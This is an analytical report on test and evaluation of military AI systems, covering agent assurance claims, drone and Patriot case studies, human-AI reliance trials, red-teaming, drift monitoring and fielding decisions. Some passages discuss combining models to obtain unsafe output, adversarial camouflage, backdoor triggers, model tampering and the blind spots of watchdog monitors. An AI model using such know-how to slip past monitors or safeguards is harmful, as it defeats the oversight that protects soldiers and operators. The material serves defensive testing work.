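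A system may be insecure even if each of its parts is secure. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination to produce unsafe output, so 43% is not an estimate of how often a planning system would fail. The experiment is still a good reason for red teams to attack the assembled system.

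### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues think agents weaken an assurance case most at the step from evidence to claim, so they recommend claiming less. They list ten claims that a programme might try to support, and leave out supervisability because the evidence for it would come from studies of human operators.

Three of the claims concern what the agent may do. The narrowest is that officers can rely on the agent for one role in a stated context, such as planning fuel for a single brigade. Developers of driverless cars make similar claims about particular roads, speeds and weather. The method works less well for military agents, because an enemy will try to create conditions that the claim does not cover.

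A programme can also claim that software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they take effect. This looks like the most dependable of the ten claims, since nobody has to predict what the model will do. Suppose a checker outside the fuel agent blocks any booking that would leave the ambulances with less than 500 litres. Testers can try bookings that would leave slightly more or slightly less than that, as they would with ordinary software. But the checker can enforce only rules that someone can write exactly, such as "keep 500 litres for the ambulances", and not instructions like "support the main effort".

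The remaining claim about permitted behaviour is that testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable. People can do this by reading the logs, but thousands of runs produce too much to read, so researchers have started using language models as judges. In the first benchmark of such judges with expert annotations, none did well on every type of task. Rewording the marking instructions without changing their meaning can also change a judge's verdict. When researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions alone, the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certification.

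Three more claims are that testers can tell a real change in behaviour over time from ordinary variation, trace the change to a cause, and correct it quickly enough for the mission. Testers measure ordinary variation by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory.

Detecting a change in an agent's performance can take many runs. Suppose the fuel agent completes 80 of 100 test tasks before fielding and 70 of 100 comparable tasks a month later. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 22 percentage points to a rise of 2, so the agent's performance may not have changed. With 400 tasks each time, the same ten-point fall would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

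Testers can look for the cause of a behaviour by replaying a recorded run with the tools' original replies, or by altering one kind of memory at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. On a deployed system, this requires a record of where each memory came from, which programmes seldom keep. Correcting an error can be harder than finding its cause. If an officer deletes a false report of a blocked road, every summary, schedule and subagent that used the report also has to be corrected.

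The last four claims concern teams of agents: that confidence in the parts carries over to the team, and that testers can observe the messages between agents, trace an error to its origin, and detect behaviour that appears only in the team. Testers can insert a known error into one message and follow what happens to it. One catalogue lists 14 kinds of failure in such teams, which testers can use as errors to insert.

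Run-to-run variation also makes teams of agents hard to test. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between runs. If adding a coordinator changes the results less than rerunning the same system does, a test of the whole team may not show whether the coordinator works.

They find overall that public documents do not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. They think a programme could support four narrower kinds of claim once the methods mature: a bounded mission, correctness judged over the sequence of actions, rules enforced during use, and a measured range of variation between runs. Some of the evidence would come only from use in service, and all of it would need an expiry date. An official might then sign a statement that the fuel agent plans deliveries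 for one brigade, cannot book trucks beyond set limits and completed 80% of its test tasks, but nobody could yet sign one saying that it plans logistics safely.

### Weighing the review

Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred where agents conflict with test methods by comparing a list of seven agent properties with descriptions of the methods. They ran no tests. Their finding that agents weaken all eight assumptions is less striking because the same team compiled the properties, extracted the assumptions and judged the conflicts. They do not report having independent readers repeat the classification. Their total of 240 practices shows how widely they searched, but a template and a full test protocol each count as one practice.

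Relying on public documents is another limitation, because classified programmes may already have solutions and people who run test ranges often know more than they write down. The interviews could have filled some of that gap, but the team recruited interviewees through personal relationships, so their views may not be typical. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The individual mechanisms are more convincing than the overall count, since several have support from experiments on civilian systems. A tester can accept without a military trial that memory can change an agent's behaviour, but would need one to measure how much it changes a particular agent over a month.

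A programme could also avoid part of the problem by buying a less flexible agent. If the fuel agent starts each day with an empty memory, uses five approved tools and has no subagents, its connections stay fixed and old test results stay relevant for longer. Long tasks would still branch in unexpected ways, and the agent would still choose which reports to read. The brigade would lose the agent's record of last week's road closures. Testers could estimate that loss by having the agent plan the same month of deliveries with and without its memory.

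## Testing the whole system with its operators

A model can pass every test described so far and still be part of a system that fails. Suppose the drone's model draws boxes on 95% of the columns the drone passes, the radio link delivers 98% of those boxes, the operator notices 90% of what arrives, and 95% of the resulting reports reach headquarters in time. If these steps are independent, headquarters learns of only about 80% of the columns in time.

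But if low sun both causes model errors and puts glare on the operator's screen, the model and the operator will tend to fail on the same columns. The overall rate would then be somewhat better than 80%, though the rate just after dawn could be very poor.

*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), divides testing into four kinds. Testers examine the model, then the model inside the system, then whether the system helps people make decisions and carry out their missions. The fourth kind is operational testing.

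### Adding one part at a time

If testers put the whole drone together at once and it misses a column, there are many possible causes. Adding one part at a time makes it easier to find the cause.

Testers start by running stored pictures through the computer that the drone will carry. On a workstation, the model might process 30 frames a second. On a small board in a sealed airframe in the desert, the chip may slow down to avoid overheating and process only one frame every three seconds. If a vehicle stays in view for 12 seconds, the model then processes four frames of it instead of 360. The test has to last as long as a patrol because the heat takes time to build up.

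The usual remedy is to compress the model by storing its parameters with fewer digits or deleting those that seem to matter least. Testers should compare the original and compressed versions vehicle by vehicle. Both might find 380 of 400 vehicles, but the compressed version might miss 12 that the original found and find 12 that the original missed. If all 12 newly missed vehicles are far from the camera, the compressed model has become worse at long range even though its total score is the same.

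Next, testers replace the stored pictures with the live camera, which adds vibration and automatic exposure, and switch on the radio link. If the box around a truck reaches the screen two seconds after the video, a truck driving at 15 metres a second will have moved 30 metres, and the operator will see a box around empty sand. Testers also cut the link without warning to check that the screen shows that the picture is old.

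Then soldiers use the display outdoors, in gloves, after several hours on duty. Testers record how long the soldiers take to notice a new box. They should also record whether anyone turns the boxes off, as soldiers might if a false one appeared every three minutes.

In the final exercise, an opposing force plays the enemy. It chooses its own routes, disguises and times, and the crew does not know when a column will come. The opposing force might jam the link for ten minutes each morning until the crew stops reporting it, then move during the next interruption. Component tests would not reveal this weakness, because it depends on the crew getting used to the interruptions.

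Exercises are expensive, so they give few trials. If the crew reports 18 of 20 columns, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 70% to 97%. Exercises are much better for finding out how several small faults combine than for measuring a detection rate.

### The Navy's drone boats

Machines that may work well on their own can fail when they have to operate around each other and around people, as US Navy tests showed in 2025. During a July test off California, one autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit the stalled boat's side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats.

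A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea drone unexpectedly sped up while a support boat was towing it. The boat capsized and its captain went into the water, according to The Independent's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology* (2025), which drew on the Reuters investigation.

Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* quotes a longer account of what appears to be the same accident. The crews towed the drones out with the engines in neutral and the autonomy software off, and were not supposed to enable it until the boats were far enough from shore. The test was meant to try autonomy software from two companies, L3Harris and Anduril, on the same type of boat. The programme had less than two months left to deliver thousands of drones.

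If that account is right, the accident happened during what everyone would have considered preparation for the test. Integration tests should cover towing too, because it involves one company's hull, another company's software and a person at the other end of the rope. They should include commands that arrive at the wrong moment, such as an order to start while the boat is still attached. The equivalent test for the July collision is to stop one boat in another's path and see whether the second avoids it.

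The same type of boat, running Anduril's Lattice software, later struck a decommissioned warship during the RIMPAC 2026 exercise, according to Sandboxx's *Navy used reconnaissance sea drones to sink 820 foot warship* (2026). The strike is good evidence that the boats can now complete an attack on a large target, but weak evidence that the 2025 faults are fixed, because it did not test whether a boat avoids its neighbours or stays still under tow.

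### Testing networks and radio links

The Department of Defense manual *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) contains the operational test office's rules for testing a complete system against physical, cyber and electronic threats. Testers look at whether the system and its users can prevent an attack, limit the damage and recover. Trained operators and the people who defend the network take part.

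The manual sets out three starting positions for a cyber attacker: no access, network access only, and both network and physical access. Testers must try all three unless one does not apply. For the drone, the third would include a red team that has a captured aircraft to work on.

The test plan must also describe how testers will assess what the defenders knew in advance. A team that knows an attack is due on Tuesday will probably find it, but may take weeks to notice an intruder when nobody has told it to look.

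Electronic-warfare testing deals with the radio spectrum, and the manual separates three conditions:

| Spectrum | What causes the difficulty | A test for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Congested | Other signals and background noise | Fly near a headquarters with all its radios on, and find the range at which the video stops being useful |
| Constrained | Limits on the unit's own transmissions, for instance to avoid detection | Switch the video off for part of the flight, and see whether the crew learns later what the model found |
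| Contested | Enemy jamming | Jam without warning, and record what the crew does and how long it takes to recover |

AI makes these tests harder to interpret. A jammed radio usually produces noise that a person can hear or see. But if a model on the ground reads the drone's video, partial jamming could make the picture blocky enough that the model misses a tank a person can still see. The link would pass a test of whether the video was good enough to watch, so testers need to run the model on the damaged video and count its misses at each level of jamming.

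A cyber attacker can also interfere with a model without breaking anything, for instance by raising the drone's detection threshold. Testers have to check whether defenders notice that the model's outputs have changed while every machine is still running.

The manual gives little guidance on how to do any of this. Its entry on AI tells testers to "consider" data poisoning, altered analytics and other attacks. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a newer manual for testing during development, adds model extraction and tampering with a model's parameters. Both lists are useful reminders, but testers would have to find the methods elsewhere, such as in the red-team work on the drone's model.

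The newer manual gives more guidance on timing. SERC's *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2025), a presentation from a university research centre that works for the Pentagon, describes government cyber tests that began only after the design was complete, often with no money or time to fix the problems found. The Department of War manual prescribes repeated rounds of testing, fixing and retesting by teams independent of the developers. Teams must run every planned test even if the system has known, unrepaired weaknesses, and may not change a plan because they expect the system to fail.

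The manual also lets testers split an attack into separate tests when running it whole would be too dangerous, and evaluate the data as if they came from one event. This is sensible for a live aircraft, but it can hide failures that occur only when the parts of the attack are combined. For example, one team might show that an intruder can change the drone's threshold, and another that crews notice when half the boxes disappear, but neither test would show whether crews notice while the link is being jammed.

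### The Army's command-system memo

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, or NGC2, connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. Anduril won a $100 million award for a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. Anduril boasted that it had the prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks later, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025).

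On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo that called for treating it as "very high risk". He wrote that an adversary was likely to gain "persistent undetectable access". According to the passage Stone quoted for Reuters, the Army could not control who saw which data, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary of press reports, adds that any authorised user had unrestricted access to data and that several applications from outside companies had serious vulnerabilities.

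Anduril replied that the report was "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program". A Palantir spokesperson told Reuters that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Palantir's statement does not contradict the memo, which blamed both the shared platform and the outside applications running on it.

The Army said it had mitigated several of the risks, Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. According to a Particle.news summary, Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said most of the problems took days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to provide the system's common data layer, its first major contract beyond the prototype. The award suggests the Army was satisfied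 with the repairs, but it doesn't show that the repairs passed a test.

Early testing is meant to find serious faults in a prototype. This prototype had seemed to work well despite its faults. Anduril's website described a live-fire exercise in which soldiers used the system for 26 howitzer missions. Those missions were evidence that it could pass fire orders to the guns, but they would not have revealed an intruder who only read the traffic, since that would not have changed the results.

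The memo concerned the platform and its applications, not the accuracy of any model. But a planning tool that drew on such a platform would depend on data that too many people could access. If someone altered a supply report, the tool might give bad advice, and without a record of user activity, investigators would struggle to find out who had done it.

The 2026 cyber manual covers prototypes as well as established programmes and calls for developmental cyber testing before every security authorisation. It took effect more than five months after Chiulli signed the memo.

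### Measuring a crew and a model together

An accurate model with secure links is of little use if the crew ignores its output or trusts it too much. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testing has concentrated on how well the technology performs and neglected how it fits in with its operators, even though that fit can change its performance. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing does list "calibrated trust" among the areas that need testing. An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, so that the operator tends to accept right answers and question wrong ones.

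Measuring this requires testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. For the drone, testers could show 200 video clips, half of which contain a column, to two groups of equally trained crews, one with boxes on the screen and one without. Testers need separate groups because a crew may remember a clip it has already seen.

The following results are invented, with each crew figure an average for the group:

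| | Crews without boxes | Model alone | Crews with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns reported, out of 100 | 80 | 90 | 88 |
| Of the 90 columns that the model marked | 74 | 90 | 87 |
| Of the 10 columns that the model missed | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| False reports, out of 100 empty clips | 5 | 10 | 6 |

Overall, crews reported 88 columns with the model's boxes and 80 without them (first row). With boxes, they reported 13 more of the columns that the model marked but five fewer of those that it missed (next two rows), because they had come to assume that the valley was empty when the screen showed no boxes.

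Those five lost columns measure over-reliance. Counting all nine the crews missed would exaggerate it, because crews without boxes also missed four of the ten. Some of the false reports may also result from over-reliance, which testers can check by counting how often crews accepted a false box. Under-reliance appears in the second row, where crews failed to report three columns the model had correctly marked.

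The same figures give an estimate of when the boxes stop helping. Let q be the share of columns that the model misses. Crews with boxes then report

0.967(1 − q) + 0.1q,

and crews without boxes report

0.822(1 − q) + 0.6q.

The two are equal when q is about 0.22, so if the model misses more than about 22% of columns, the crews would do better with the boxes turned off. A calculated paint pattern that fools the model but not a person could easily raise the miss rate above that level. Low sun could do the same if it impaired the crews' own eyesight less than the model's detection.

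This assumes that crews' behavior doesn't change as the model gets worse, which is doubtful. After enough obvious mistakes, crews would probably distrust the model, and some might ignore correct boxes too. Testers can check this by giving different groups of crews models with different error rates.

The trial also has too few model errors. One success in ten has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 40%, even before accounting for every crew having seen the same ten clips. Adding more clips that the model gets wrong would narrow the interval, but it would also teach the crews to distrust the model. Testers could instead give each crew a long series of clips that the model mostly gets right, place the few errors at different points for different crews, and combine the results.

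Crews can also stay alert more easily in a trial where half the clips contain a column than on a real patrol. They may rely on the model more in the fifth hour of watching empty sand, so at least part of the trial should be long and uneventful. Officers supervising an AI agent need a similar test, though they have to judge a sequence of actions instead of a box.

Testers can then try to improve the crew's part of the system. Showing the model's confidence beside each box might help, though it would have made matters worse with the Air Force's target-recognition program, which was overconfident. Training can also help if crews practise on the model's actual mistakes instead of on a demonstration in which it always works.

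### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot classified targets automatically, using rules written by people rather than a learned model. The case is still useful because its failures of classification, communication and operator reliance could all occur in a system that uses a learned model.

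The Tornado was shot down in late March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry said the criteria for that class were "very broad" because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. In the terms used for the drone's tests, Patriot's rules were written for a much wider mission envelope than the one it was used in.

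The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have identified it by radio. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Ministry of Defence suspected the equipment had lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working normally. The crew therefore had no reason to turn back or warn anyone.

Communication was the next safeguard to fail. The battery was operating in autonomous mode, which FlightGlobal connects with the state of its communications suite. In air defence, "autonomous" generally means that a unit is working without direction from headquarters, not that its computer decides when to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found more widely that the links and software for Patriot, warning aircraft and Navy ships to share and match their information routinely were "simply not there". A battery could be "very much alone", although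 people tended to assume that such sharing was routine.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed procedures and the rules of engagement, and investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official account of US Central Command's findings. The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". Relying on the software this way would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when people have no time to examine each target, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

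A very low error rate can still be unacceptable. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. But it engaged only nine missiles, so two of its 11 targets, or about 18%, were friendly. Its precision was poor for the same reason as the drone's precision in the desert.

Ordinary test flights would have been unlikely to find the problem. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one friendly sortie in 20,500 would end in a shootdown, testers would need about 61,400 sorties without one, more than the coalition flew in the war. They could learn more by making the safeguards fail on purpose. They could switch off the IFF, disconnect the battery and have an aircraft fly somewhat like an anti-radiation missile. A few dozen simulated engagements under these conditions might be enough to show that crews often fire.

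*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 shot down in early April for an Iraqi missile. Adding people to check a decision helps less than it seems to if they all look at the same computed track. A test of such a check has to give the operators a wrong classification and some evidence against it, such as an implausible speed, and count how many hold their fire.

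In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because its pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. An integration test limited to Patriot would have covered Patriot's misidentification of aircraft but not this error by a pilot.

Commanders responded during the war by barring crews from using fully automatic mode and telling pilots to use a more reliable, unencrypted form of IFF, according to the Trench Art newsletter article *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Defense Science Board later called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft.

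More operator control could make Patriot less effective against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and the Board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. An operator who pauses to question every classification may wait too long when the missile is real. Testers of the revised procedure would therefore have to mix real missile tracks with misclassified aircraft, and report both the friendly aircraft crews shot down and the missiles they let through.

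The encrypted IFF, called Mode IV, had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. The Board said it was "puzzled" that there had never been enough support to fix the fault permanently.

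## What test results establish, and for how long

If a red team paints a tank with a new pattern and a drone's model misses the tank on each of ten flights past it, the drone has a weakness that others can confirm by repeating the flights. If the team works for six weeks and finds no such pattern, that shows only that these testers did not find one with the access and effort they had.

A finding that an attack works also applies only to the model version flown in the test, at that distance and in that light. But while no number of unsuccessful attacks can prove that paint cannot hide a tank from the drone, one repeatable failure of the complete system is enough to disprove it.

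A failed search is more reassuring if it was likely to find any workable pattern that existed. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that such a pattern exists, and a 60% chance that the red team would find it if it did. After the team fails, the chance that a pattern exists drops to about 29%. If the team had a 95% chance of finding it, the figure drops to about 5%. Nobody knows the team's true success rate, but a second team can estimate it by planting weaknesses in copies of the model and counting how many the first team finds. The estimate will probably be too high, because the planted weaknesses are limited to those somebody already knew how to make.

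More testing would narrow this gap but not close it. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report advising the US Air Force, concludes that testers cannot cover every cyber breach that might expose a model or try every possible backdoor trigger. It also finds that defences designed against known attacks do not work against new ones.

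The committee thought attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with the usual protections. That is more convincing for a server in a guarded building than for a drone that can crash behind enemy lines, where an adversary could recover it and examine its model.

### An assurance case for the drone

If testers cannot try everything, a programme can limit what it claims about the system. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues from the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory propose one main claim for every military AI system. The claim is that, within its "defined scope", the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. A programme would break this claim into smaller ones, collect evidence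 for each, and ask the people who will rely on the system to accept the argument.

A short case for the drone might look like this. The results are the invented ones from its earlier tests.

| Claim | Evidence | Does the evidence support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Around midday over open desert, this version of the model finds at least 90% of vehicles in ordinary camouflage | It found 352 of 360 in the independent test set | Yes |
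| It does the same just after dawn | It found 28 of 40 | No |
| A trained crew reports at least two-thirds of columns | Crews reported 18 of 20 in an exercise | Yes, but only just |
| No paint pattern cuts detection at 150 metres below 80% | Four specialists with the model's parameters found none in six weeks | Only for the patterns they tried |
| The drone is safe against any enemy | None, and no test could provide it | No |

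The model found 98% of the midday vehicles, but the first claim uses 90% because the 95% confidence interval, corrected for vehicles seen on the same flight, is about 91% to 99%. The claim also depends on the next desert resembling the one in the test pictures, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

The fourth claim needs rewording before anyone signs it, so that it reports the specialists' effort and best result instead of ruling out every pattern.

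A narrow claim can also mislead. If the drone's scope covers only ordinary camouflage, the main claim remains true even if the enemy uses something else and a column gets through. Kapusta and colleagues want the scope to include foreseeable misuse, but they set no performance thresholds and prescribe no test methods. The system's developers set the criteria by which others express their confidence, so they have some room to choose claims they can easily meet. The drone's future users should therefore see the rejected claims as well as the accepted ones.

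The proposal is more persuasive about combining evidence. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes a security test of its software and a safety test of its mechanics, but nobody has checked whether a misleading picture could make it move dangerously. Writing down the main claim would make that omission easier to notice. They acknowledge that programmes would need more detail to apply the framework.

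### How use departs from the test

A drone may no longer carry the model named in its test report. Engineers can check by computing a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model file or its settings, and comparing it with the tested version's. A different fingerprint does not mean that the new version is worse. To find out, testers run a regression test, which repeats old tests to see whether anything has stopped working.

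According to the National Academies, Project Maven's testers caught such a failure in 2019–20, when an update to an image model already in service performed worse than the version it was to replace. Every earlier update had been an improvement, so they repeated the tests with more data, but the results did not get better. Although users needed the update immediately, the team chose to wait for an explanation rather than assume the tests were at fault and field it. The team then discovered that the vendor had lost several key data scientists, and that their less experienced replacements had not tested the update enough.

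Maven's testers matched the length of each test to the size of the change, and most later versions had shorter tests than the first few. Shorter tests save time, but the bad update came after a run of good ones, and a list of software changes would not have mentioned the vendor's staff losses. It would be sensible to require every update to pass a fixed test, however small the vendor says the change is. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, who served on the committee that described the episode, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating.

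Conditions can change even if the model does not. The National Academies point out that this often happens gradually, as landscapes change or dirt builds up on a sensor, and that updating a sensor's software can have the same effect. The unit can look for drift by comparing the brightness and contrast of its video, and the model's confidence scores, with those recorded during testing.

These comparisons miss some important changes and flag some harmless ones. A tank that measures 40 by 20 pixels fills about 0.04% of a high-definition frame, so repainting it barely affects the frame's average brightness. A new exposure setting changes every pixel but may do no harm. If the drift matters, the contractor can retrain the model for the new conditions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had to retrain software that estimates radar pictures of rainfall from lightning, satellite and weather-model data before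 it would work in different parts of the world. Until the retrained model passes its tests, the unit can restrict flights to the conditions the old tests covered.

An enemy that has found a weakness will try to hide it. The unit may get a hint when a patrol meets a column that the drone should have seen, or when soldiers capture a vehicle with odd markings. A crashed drone that nobody recovered is also a warning. A red team can then test the captured markings and search for similar ones, but it will always work from what the enemy has already used.

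The National Academies committee suggested considering "battle reserve" models, which an armed force would presumably keep out of use until a war so that an enemy could not study them. Such a model would start the war with no record of operational use. RAND's attempt to make spare models by dividing up the training data also produced weaker models.

Crews change their habits as well. During the tests, the operator checked each box by eye before reporting it. After two quiet months, the same operator may report every box as soon as it appears. This would appear in the logs as a fall in the usual delay between a box and a report, from eight seconds to one. The logs would also record whether crews had turned the boxes off. Browne and Bailey (2025) write in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that past military automation has produced both blind faith and outright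 rejection, and they want programmes to give operators a way to report problems. Crews may be more careful in practice sessions than on patrol, which would limit how much training on the model's mistakes can help.

### When evidence expires

According to the National Academies, a weapon in the Air Force's traditional process passes its developmental and operational tests, enters service, and may reach "full operational capability" several years later, when its testing and development are complete. For Kapusta and colleagues, assurance requires work that continues for as long as the system is in use. They call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies a possible risk that nobody had anticipated.

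They do not specify which tests to repeat. For the drone, different events undermine different evidence, so the whole test programme need not start again after each one.

| Event | Evidence in doubt | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor retrains or compresses the model | Every result for the old version, including the red team's | Run both versions on the same withheld pictures, fly a few passes, and calculate new paint patterns |
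| The unit moves from desert to forest | Detection and false-alarm rates, and radio range | Build a new independent test set from forest flights, then hold an exercise there |
| The drone gets a new camera | Detection rates, and the distances at which paint works | Fly over plain and painted vehicles at several heights |
| The enemy recovers a drone | Any claim that relies on keeping the model secret | Have a red team attack the model with full access, if none has yet |
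| Crews get a new display or shorter training | Results for crews using the boxes | Repeat the trial of crews with and without boxes |

A fixed expiry date is still useful when none of these events is known to have happened, because the unit may have missed one. The date is a matter of judgement. A year might suit a drone facing an enemy that rarely changes its methods, but a month would be safer in a war where both sides repaint and retrain constantly.

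Testers have much less time with staff tools built on commercial language models. Suppose a full test takes ten weeks and begins the day a model is released. If officials meet the Department of War's 30-day deadline for deploying the model, staff may use it for almost six weeks before the results arrive. The vendor may have released another model by then. The order that set the deadline also calls for measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact. Officers could use an assistant more while its summaries got worse, so a programme also needs to count errors. One compromise would be to run a one-day regression test and keep the old model available until the full test ends.

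### Monitoring when nobody knows the truth

The National Academies call it a "certainty" that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data, and recommend adding instruments to fielded systems. A watchdog, one form of monitoring, is a separate program that compares a system's output with set limits and takes over if the output goes outside them. Testers can check a watchdog by simulating a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and seeing whether the watchdog reacts. It should catch a model that suddenly draws 500 boxes a minute, but it is much less likely to catch one that fails to draw a box around a single column, because drawing no boxes is correct when a valley is empty.

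Testers know where the tanks are, so they can count both false alarms and missed tanks. In combat, the operator looks at each box the model draws and usually notices false alarms, but if the model and the operator both miss a column of tanks, nobody records an error. Patrol logs can therefore give a fair estimate of the model's precision but not of its detection rate.

Analysts cannot tell from the number of reports alone whether the detection rate has fallen. Suppose crews report 19 columns in May and 10 in June. The enemy may have sent 20 columns each month while the detection rate fell from 95% to 50%, or the rate may have stayed at 95% while the enemy sent about half as many columns in June.

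A unit can create some known cases by flying past its own vehicles. Suppose it does this once a day and orders a retest if the model misses the column on five or more of 30 passes. If the true detection rate is still 95% and the passes are independent, the unit will order an unnecessary retest in about 1.6% of months. If the rate has fallen to 75%, it will order a retest within a month about 90% of the time. This check takes little effort and can reveal a dirty lens or a bad update. It can't show whether new enemy paint has reduced detection, because the unit's own vehicles don't have that paint.

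Other sources can partly establish where enemy forces were. If patrols and radar find 40 columns in places the drone was watching at the time, and the drone's crews had reported 30 of them, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. That rate is low enough to justify a retest, although the sample is too small to prove a fall from the 90% that crews achieved in the exercise. The estimate may also be too high, since a column that is easy for a patrol to see is probably easy for the drone to see too.

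Some developers of driverless cars save recordings of moments when the software and the driver disagree. The drone could similarly save video whenever the operator reports an unboxed vehicle or rejects a box. These clips would help the contractor improve the model, but they would not include the columns that both the model and the operator missed.

Sending the clips back may be difficult because commercial monitoring systems often assume a fast, constant connection, which many forward units will not have in a war. The National Academies committee therefore expected that some units would have to retrain and retest models in the field. That would create local versions with little evidence to support them, and it could let the enemy influence the training, because the new pictures may show scenes the enemy staged.

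Monitoring in combat is therefore useful for finding breakdowns, gradual drift and false alarms. It gives a rough, late estimate of how many columns the system missed, and almost no warning of an attack that the enemy is saving for an important day.

### Staged fielding and withdrawal

Under staged fielding, a few units receive the drone first, and others follow if it performs well. This limits the harm from a fault that the tests missed. Staging updates also helps a unit compare versions of the model when it doesn't know how many columns were actually present. If the unit assigns the old and new versions to patrols at random, both should meet about the same number of columns.

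Suppose the old version leads to 45 confirmed reports and the new one to 25, from equal numbers of patrols. If the columns turn up independently, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably worse, even though nobody knows how many columns passed. The comparison would not reveal a weakness that both versions share, and an enemy could wait until every unit has the drone before exploiting such a weakness.

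Someone must also be able to withdraw the model. Browne and Bailey say a programme should have version control and a fallback or "kill switch", among other arrangements, because a system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" later. The drone's crew could turn off the boxes and watch the plain video, or technicians could reinstall the previous version. Both options need preparation, because crews lose the skill of searching without boxes if they never practise it, and a contractor may stop supporting old versions.

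The programme should choose the threshold for withdrawal before there is pressure to keep flying. In the invented trial of crews with and without boxes, the boxes did more harm than good once the model missed more than about 22% of columns. The unit might therefore order a retest after five misses in 30 passes, and immediately turn the boxes off if there are eight (27%). A local commander should be able to turn them off without asking the programme office, which may be on another continent, but should need new test results to turn them back on.

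An enemy that learned this rule could try to trigger it, for instance by using a rare disguise where it was sure to be noticed, so that the army stopped trusting a model that worked well against everything else. In the drone example, the crews would lose the boxes but still have the video. Withdrawal would do far more harm in a missile-defence system whose operators cannot react in time without automation, and its commander might reasonably keep a faulty model running until a replacement was ready.

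## Deciding whether to field the system

An official deciding whether soldiers should get the hypothetical drone has to weigh the faults that testers found, and the risks they could not rule out, against what the unit would do without it. Test results alone therefore do not settle the decision. The official can send the drone back for repair, limit how crews use it, field it as it stands, or refuse it.

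### From the test report to a signature

The testers report first. For the drone, they would write that the model found 98% of vehicles around midday but only 70% just after dawn, and that trained crews reported 18 of 20 columns in the exercise. They should also list what they did not test, such as flights over forest, because a reader might otherwise assume the drone had passed those tests too.

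The programme office then decides whether to repair each fault or limit how the system is used. The contractor could retrain the model on pictures taken at dawn, but the new model would need new tests, including a new attack by the red team. It would be quicker to tell crews not to rely on the boxes for two hours after sunrise, though having the software switch the boxes off during those hours would be safer. An enemy that learns about the limit may start moving its columns at dawn.

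A named official then accepts or refuses the residual risk. For the drone, the official might sign a statement that crews will miss about one column in ten in good light, that an enemy with a copy of the model may find a better disguise than the red team did, and that nobody knows how the drone performs over forest. Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, requires more senior officials to accept the more serious risks, with the agreement of a user representative, so a programme manager cannot accept a serious danger to soldiers alone. Another official judges whether the system is secure enough to operate, as in the Army's 2025 memo on its command-system prototype.

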